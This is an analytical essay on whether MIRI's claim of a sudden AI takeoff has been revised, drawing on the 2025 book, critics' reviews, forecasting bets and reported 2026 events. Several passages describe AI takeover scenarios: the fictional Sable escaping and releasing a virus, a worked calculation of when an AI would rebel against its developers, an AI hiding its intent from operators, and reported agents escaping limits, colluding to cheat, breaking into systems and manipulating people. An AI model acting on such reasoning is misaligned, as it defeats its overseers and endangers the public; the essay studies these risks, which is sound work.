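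Bourgon wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected. The models had made it seem more plausible to them that people could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Yudkowsky had told Fridman nearly the same thing, so he was not alone at MIRI in revising his view of what scaling could do.

MIRI was concerned about when general AI would arrive. How quickly AI would improve after that, known as takeoff speed, was not among its reasons for the new strategy. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers expected general AI in under ten years. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, partly because one researcher answered 52. Someone who expected human-level AI in nine years, then twenty years of gradual improvement, could have voted for the new strategy because they thought alignment research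 would take even longer.

LLMs had not caused most of the pessimism either. Soares had written in December 2020 that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment. ChatGPT was released eight months later. The main change in 2023 was that MIRI saw a political alternative.

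In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, who led MIRI's communications, set out how MIRI would pursue that alternative. The goal was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. She argued that nothing less would stop misaligned AI from destroying humanity, and she too did not appeal to takeoff speed in her argument.

### "The Problem" and the case for a short stay at human level

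MIRI repeated the speed claim in *The Problem* (2024), a long introduction to its position. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, reposted it on the forum LessWrong in August 2025 and explained that they had written it independently of the forthcoming book. They took recent progress in machine learning as a sign that AI able to do anything a human can was now within reach. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it was still two decades away.

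They then claimed that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, citing the record of automation as part of their evidence. In Go, they wrote, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best.

Some arithmetic with Christiano's figures suggests that this example supports the speed claim better than the discontinuity claim. If 600 Elo points separated the weakest professional from the strongest (an invented number), Go programs gaining 200 points a year, their old trend, would need three years to cross that range. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 3,200 points over the best program of 2012 averages 640 points a year, and at that pace the crossing would take about eleven months. AI will pass through the human range quickly whenever that range is narrow compared with yearly progress, whether or not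 there is a jump. The width of the range is much less clear for something like running a research laboratory.

MIRI's other arguments are about the advantages of machines over brains. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. AI systems also already write prose and code far faster than people. MIRI argues that they would keep this advantage once they could think as well as the best humans, though speed alone has not made them superintelligent.

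MIRI also kept the argument from recursive self-improvement, and used I. J. Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for it. But MIRI drew a fairly modest conclusion from all this, that AI is much less likely to stay for long at about the level of the best human scientists and engineers. This is the speed claim without a commitment to hours or weeks, and it doesn't require a jump.

In one passage that does fit how LLMs turned out, MIRI advised against thinking in terms of "human-level" AI and expected weak AIs to show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". But such a mix makes the claim about takeoff speed harder to assess. If an AI is superhuman at mathematics for three years before it can manage an office, observers could date the start of takeoff to either event, and their estimates of its length would differ by three years.

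### What the 2025 book needs and what it leaves out

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, with an extensive online supplement. Its main claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die. This claim doesn't depend on how long it takes to build one.

LLMs appear in the book mainly as evidence that developers don't understand what they make. Yudkowsky and Soares call modern AI "grown, not crafted", because training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody knows what most of the numbers do. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, notes that they think the field is closer to alchemy than to science. They also use LLMs to argue that training an AI to solve hard problems teaches it to push past obstacles. In one example,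 OpenAI's model o1 was taking a hacking test when one of the target servers failed to start. The model found a way to start the server and got the answer directly. This supports the view that capable AI will act as though it wants things, which is a premise of the generalization claim, but it isn't evidence about takeoff speed.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves open whether LLMs will become superintelligent or whether the field might need another invention as important as the transformer. This is consistent with what Yudkowsky said after GPT-4, but it makes the book hard to test against LLM progress. If LLMs had stalled in 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares could have said that the next invention was still to come.

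Yudkowsky and Soares still believe in thresholds. Soares discussed threshold effects in intelligence and the lack of any second try in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), published two days after their book. Their usual example of a threshold is still the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

The book's middle chapters tell a story about an AI called Sable, which a fictional company, Galvanic, runs overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Galvanic has combined several new techniques, including a better memory and a way to get more out of many copies thinking in parallel, so the story begins with something like a jump. The rest of the story moves more slowly. Sable escapes, runs copies of itself on unmonitored machines, gathers money and human helpers, and eventually releases a virus.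 It has its own alignment problem, since a smarter successor might not share its goals, so it puts off making itself much smarter and becomes a superintelligence only near the end.

Delaying the intelligence explosion made Yudkowsky and Soares's case harder, because they had to explain how an AI could defeat humanity before becoming overwhelmingly intelligent. Sable wins partly because they wrote the story that way, so its victory is not evidence that a real AI would win. But the story does make clear that they don't think their conclusion depends on an explosion.

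They still expect a fast takeoff, however. Soares said in an October 2026 podcast that a real escaped AI would probably move faster than the one in the book, and described what he had in mind as "an intelligence explosion" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He compared his confidence to that of someone watching a novice play chess against Magnus Carlsen, who knows who will win but not which piece will deliver checkmate. On this view, takeoff speed is a detail, like the choice of piece. Soares has a firm opinion about it, but his case does not depend on it.

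### The first anniversary

On 16 September 2026, a year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Its review of events starts with coding agents, LLM-based programs such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that carry out tasks on their own. In 2025 these agents became able to automate software work that takes hours, and ordinary programmers began to notice. This is evidence of rapid progress, but growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete is also the kind of trend that Christiano would have extrapolated.

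Yudkowsky and colleagues also write that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability on the level of a nation state in its model Mythos. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an attempt to head off a cybersecurity crisis. Of the events they cite, the Mythos discovery comes closest to the thresholds Yudkowsky described in TIME, since a developer apparently found a dangerous ability it had not set out to create. But an ability can surprise its developer and still be on trend. Showing a discontinuity would require comparing Mythos with earlier models on the same hacking tasks, which they don't do in their account of it.

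They describe the summer's incidents at greater length. From May, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their limits and reached the internet. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and in July some broke into another company's systems. Anthropic had a similar incident in which an AI manipulated people. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that the events had been considerably worse than this account suggested. The delay supports Yudkowsky's worry that something important could happen at a laboratory without the world finding out in time.

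The incidents are mainly evidence about the generalization claim, and they support it in some ways and count against it in others. Highly capable agents did things that nobody wanted, on a scale that would have sounded far-fetched in 2022. But Yudkowsky had argued in "AGI Ruin" that many of the worst problems would not show up in weaker systems, and agents that could not take over the world were already deceiving people, seeking resources and coordinating against their developers' wishes. Researchers can study those failures, as Christiano had predicted. Soares's 2022 warning against reading much into how AIs behave before the sharp left turn applies to these failures too.

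Soares told the same podcast that the July break-in gave him hope, because it had shown the public parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knew, doing lasting harm. He still thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left.

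## Was the claim of a sudden jump revised or restated?

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* noticed that it hardly mentions a sudden jump, and disagree about why. Some think Yudkowsky and Soares stopped defending the jump but still rely on it. Others think Yudkowsky and Soares turned it into a claim about how capabilities and alignment generalize. MIRI's defenders answer that the core argument never needed a jump.

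| Text | Speed claim | Discontinuity claim | Generalization claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2008 posts | Weeks or hours | Yes | Not the subject |
| 2021 exchange with Christiano | Two hours to a couple of years, as Cotra recalled | Expects some trends to break upwards | Not the subject |
| "AGI Ruin" (2022) | Fast gains "seem likely" | Not needed | Yes |
| Soares on the sharp left turn (2022) | No time scale | Expects a sharp rise, but doesn't measure it against a trend | Yes |
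| The 2025 book | A brief mention | Not needed | Yes |

In an early post quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Yudkowsky made the discontinuity claim outright. He called recursive self-improvement the sharpest break with the past but "nowhere near being the only such factor". He counted the arrival of human intelligence as another discontinuity.

### The charge that the argument still needs a jump

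Clara Collier, reviewing the book in Asterisk, found only two sentences on fast takeoff, both in the introduction, but she thinks the later chapters depend on it. She thinks the book's argument from the first critical try makes sense only if the AI in that test is so unlike earlier ones that studying the earlier ones teaches us little. If progress is continuous, even fairly fast, she expects more than one try. After seeing an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

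She also pointed out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intellect of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but LLMs have spent years there. If we count ChatGPT in late 2022 as the village idiot and the AI proofs of 2026 as something like Einstein, AI took about four years to cross that range in mathematics. That is much longer than Yudkowsky expected, but not far outside the few years that the speed claim allows.

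Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), and Collier narrowed her criticism in the comments on his post. She agreed that she had been wrong to say the argument depended on "foom", its most extreme version, but she still thought it needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first general AI and the systems before it. She also stressed that the book claims everyone will die, which is harder to defend than the claim that everyone might. In her view, gradual progress gives us a decent chance of being fine, and the book doesn't rule that chance out.

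The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar complaint, though he accepts much of the speed claim and thinks AI might go from automating AI research to superintelligence in months or years. In a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he objects that the book skips the period in between, when people could put huge amounts of AI labour into alignment and would learn much more about what the first superintelligences will be like. They would align an AI slightly below human level, use it to help align the next one, and repeat the process. This plan requires AI capabilities to increase in small steps, but those steps can be fast, so it conflicts with the discontinuity claim more than with the speed claim.

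Much of the argument was about Sable, the AI in the book's story. Collier saw a jump in its overnight run, because Sable becomes able to improve itself and plan a successful escape, which no earlier model in the story could do. Rob Bensinger (2025) of MIRI, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said the run was based on o3, an OpenAI model that had just finished the ARC-AGI test. He thought the field regularly takes steps of that size, and that they add up to fairly smooth curves. One participant in the discussion with Collier made the same point about GPT-4 and GPT-5. Between those models, OpenAI had added tool use, training on hard problems with room to reason, and large amounts of AI-generated training data.

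Collier replied that Yudkowsky and Soares can't claim both that Sable only does more of what earlier models did and that lessons from those models' failures won't help to contain it, because if the lessons don't help, something important has changed abruptly. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks present research is useless. It has less force against Harms, who thinks the research is relevant but won't be enough.

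### The charge that the jump became a claim about generalization

Scott Alexander's review of the book supports this second reading. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares still imagined a single AI that "wakes up" and becomes dangerous too fast for anyone to notice. He had argued with them about it but still didn't understand why they believed it, and could only refer his readers to the essay on the sharp left turn.

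Yudkowsky has also changed how he describes the alignment problem. In his older writing he worried about near misses, such as an AI that valued love, happiness and novelty but not freedom. In a 2025 comment that both Harms and Bensinger quote, he said current technology was too crude to get that close. He now expected training to get some of an AI's goals roughly right in familiar situations, but he expected its strongest preferences outside those situations to be very different from what its developers had hoped. This is the generalization claim, and he said explicitly that current technology had changed his emphasis.

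The dates don't fit the idea that ChatGPT forced the change, however. Yudkowsky had said in 2017 that something like foom didn't need self-improvement, and both main statements of the generalization claim came out months before ChatGPT. The generalization claim also can't replace the older claim of a sudden jump, because the two are independent. Anyone who stops predicting a jump has given up a prediction, whatever they say about goals.

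*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), is less charitable. The three run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither LLMs nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way. They also say that when new evidence seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares, the two reply that their theory was compatible with it all along. To Barnett and his colleagues, it makes little difference whether Yudkowsky and Soares are reinterpreting old claims or the claims were always vague, because either way the theory explains things only afterwards.

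The critics are wrong that Yudkowsky and MIRI explained everything afterwards. Soares said in 2022 that good behaviour before the sharp left turn would tell us little, and Yudkowsky admitted that GPT-4 had surprised him. But a theory that discounts most of the evidence in advance is still hard to test, so a weaker version of the critics' complaint still holds.

They also compare Yudkowsky and Soares to someone who suspects a colleague of bringing homemade cookies to the office to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is only partly fair. We trust colleagues because we have long experience of people like them, including people who could have done harm and didn't, but nobody has any experience of AIs that could take over the world.

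### The defence that the argument never needed a jump

Harms went through a summary of the book's central points and asked which ones depended on foom. He concluded that several hold however fast AI improves, namely that superintelligence is possible, that AI minds are alien and opaque, that training won't reliably make them nice, and that most goals make power useful. He compared the remaining premise, that humanity gets only one chance, to deflecting an asteroid. We have learned a lot from flying spacecraft, but we might still get only one attempt, because missing would be fatal.

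Bensinger went further and denied that a gradual takeoff would help much. He compared a gradual takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. Slower progress would give researchers more time, but he compared them to alchemists given ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. The alchemy comparison assumes that alignment research is as far from success as alchemy was, and MacAskill and Collier mainly dispute that assumption.

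Harms conceded to Collier that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and said that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky. So he was defending the view that building superintelligence soon would be extremely dangerous, which doesn't require a sudden jump. A jump is one thing that could have provided the extra support needed to claim that everyone would almost certainly die.

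### Does the first critical try need a jump?

Bensinger's best example is a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army never jumps in size, but it eventually becomes big enough for a coup. Tests of the general's loyalty before then won't reliably show what he will do afterward.

A made-up example shows how smooth growth in capability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI gets 60% of what it wants if it obeys its developers. If it openly defies them and wins, it gets everything, and if it loses, they shut it down and it gets nothing. On average, defiance gets it more than obedience only if its chance of winning is above 60%. Suppose that chance starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month. The AI obeys for sixty months and rebels in the sixty-first, so its behaviour changes abruptly even though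 its capability grew steadily throughout.

Yudkowsky had described such a threshold in the 2021 exchange with Christiano. He imagined an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, to avoid getting caught, while an AI confident of hiding everything would act. The weaker AI might come only two hours before the stronger one. So he already had an argument that didn't require a jump in capability, though he also expected the world to end abruptly.

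The invented numbers also support the critics' case. The rebellion in month 61 has a 39% chance of failing, and the developers would learn a lot from a failure. If obedience gave the AI only 5% of what it wanted, it would rebel in month six, with a 94% chance of losing. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon would also have a reason to act early, while one that could safely wait would hold out for better odds and give less warning. If there were many AIs with different goals and estimates of their chances, some would probably act too soon.

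Barnett and colleagues give Microsoft as an example of something that nobody can simply switch off but that also can't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend a long time in that middle range, where AIs can resist control in some circumstances but people can still correct them. They also cite the record from GPT-1 to GPT-5, over which OpenAI made its models much more controllable by releasing them, finding problems and fixing those problems in later versions, without any single solution to alignment.

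Collier doubts that there is one level of intelligence at which an AI can take over. However clever the AI, a plot to use an engineered virus might fail for lack of laboratory data, and its success would also depend heavily on how people and other AIs responded. If so, the threshold in the example is a wide range that keeps moving, which gives people more chances to notice trouble but makes it harder to know when they have crossed it.

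The defenders accept that there will be warnings. Harms thinks there is already a steady trickle, but that the warnings aren't blatant enough to make most developers change course. Bensinger adds that developers who trained the general to stop thinking about a coup couldn't safely check whether the training would hold once a coup could succeed. The AI agents that escaped their limits in 2026 fit both accounts, because they disobeyed long before they could have won, and developers may have fixed only the symptoms.

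So the argument about the first critical try doesn't depend on a jump. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, pointed out that if progress is gradual, the argument depends on the crucial problems not showing up in weaker models even if people look hard for them. A jump would make that more likely. Without one, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show it another way, and the threshold example does so only for an AI that is patient and good at hiding.

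### The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts

The best-recorded test of Yudkowsky's and Christiano's opposing views is the forecasts they made in 2021 about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Christiano wrote up the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem at one of them.

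In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental LLMs had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Christiano accepted that the event he and Yudkowsky had forecast had happened. Yudkowsky had given it a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, a likelihood ratio of 2, so the result should double the odds on whichever views led Yudkowsky to the higher forecast. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour.

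A factor of two is weak evidence. Someone who had thought Christiano's outlook four times as likely as Yudkowsky's would still think it twice as likely afterward. Both men had thought a gold medal improbable, and Christiano warned that neither had studied the question carefully.

The result is mainly evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would make him expect powerful AI sooner, perhaps raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He also said he would learn little from it about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so there was almost no trend for a gold medal to break.

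The progress that followed also looks fairly gradual. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* records that Google's specialized system AlphaProof solved four of the six problems in 2024. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that all five problems solved in 2025 were easier than the hardest one AlphaProof had solved. The sixth was exceptionally hard, and neither company's model solved it. Epoch AI saw reliability as the main advance, since the models had to produce complete proofs in a single submission.

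OpenAI's model was more general than AlphaProof. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the company had not used a narrow method designed for the task. This supports Yudkowsky against Hanson, who expected specialized components to matter more. It is weaker evidence against Christiano, who expected general models to keep getting better.

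Christiano wrote that an AI winning a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard" takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than gradual scaling does. Those figures imply that he gave gold about a 13% chance if takeoff would be hard and 6% if it wouldn't. Bensinger cites this against MacAskill and notes that Christiano lost the bet. But Christiano had also said he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

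### Whether the acceleration of 2026 favours either side

In November 2026 METR, an organization that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

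Yudkowsky has described this feedback since 2008, and it is now large enough to measure, but Christiano expected it too. In the equation dI/dt = h + a · I^r, where h is the contribution of human researchers, progress is twice the human-only rate when AI's contribution, a · I^r, equals h. If the equation is roughly right and AI caused the whole speed-up, Anthropic has reached the crossover that both men predicted, though they disagreed about how fast ability would grow after it.

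A faster pace is also different from a jump. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier pace. After a year at twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would be one year ahead of the old trend, compared with about ten years for AlphaGo Zero. METR compared average rates, so its estimate can't show whether the change came gradually or all at once.

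The pace may well rise further. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automating AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives a 10–20% chance to much larger explosions. Even five years of progress in one year could follow a smooth curve, but it would leave very little time for the learning between steps that he and Collier hope for. Smooth progress at that speed could therefore do much of the damage that Yudkowsky once expected from a jump.

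Christiano now thinks AI could advance very fast. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

That forecast is hard to reconcile with Christiano's 2018 test for a slow takeoff, because superintelligence by late 2027 would arrive long before world output could double over four years. Takeoff could then count as slow only if the economy took years to respond. Yudkowsky had predicted that the economy would barely react until very late, so on this point Christiano's short scenario looks more like Yudkowsky's forecast than his own.

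The acceleration therefore supports both men's views over the view that decades would pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, but it barely helps decide between them on whether there will be a jump. They disagree more about what people could do during a fast takeoff. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. Bensinger, partly paraphrasing a colleague, expects humans and AIs that are not yet superhuman to make "basically none" of the progress needed if they race ahead.
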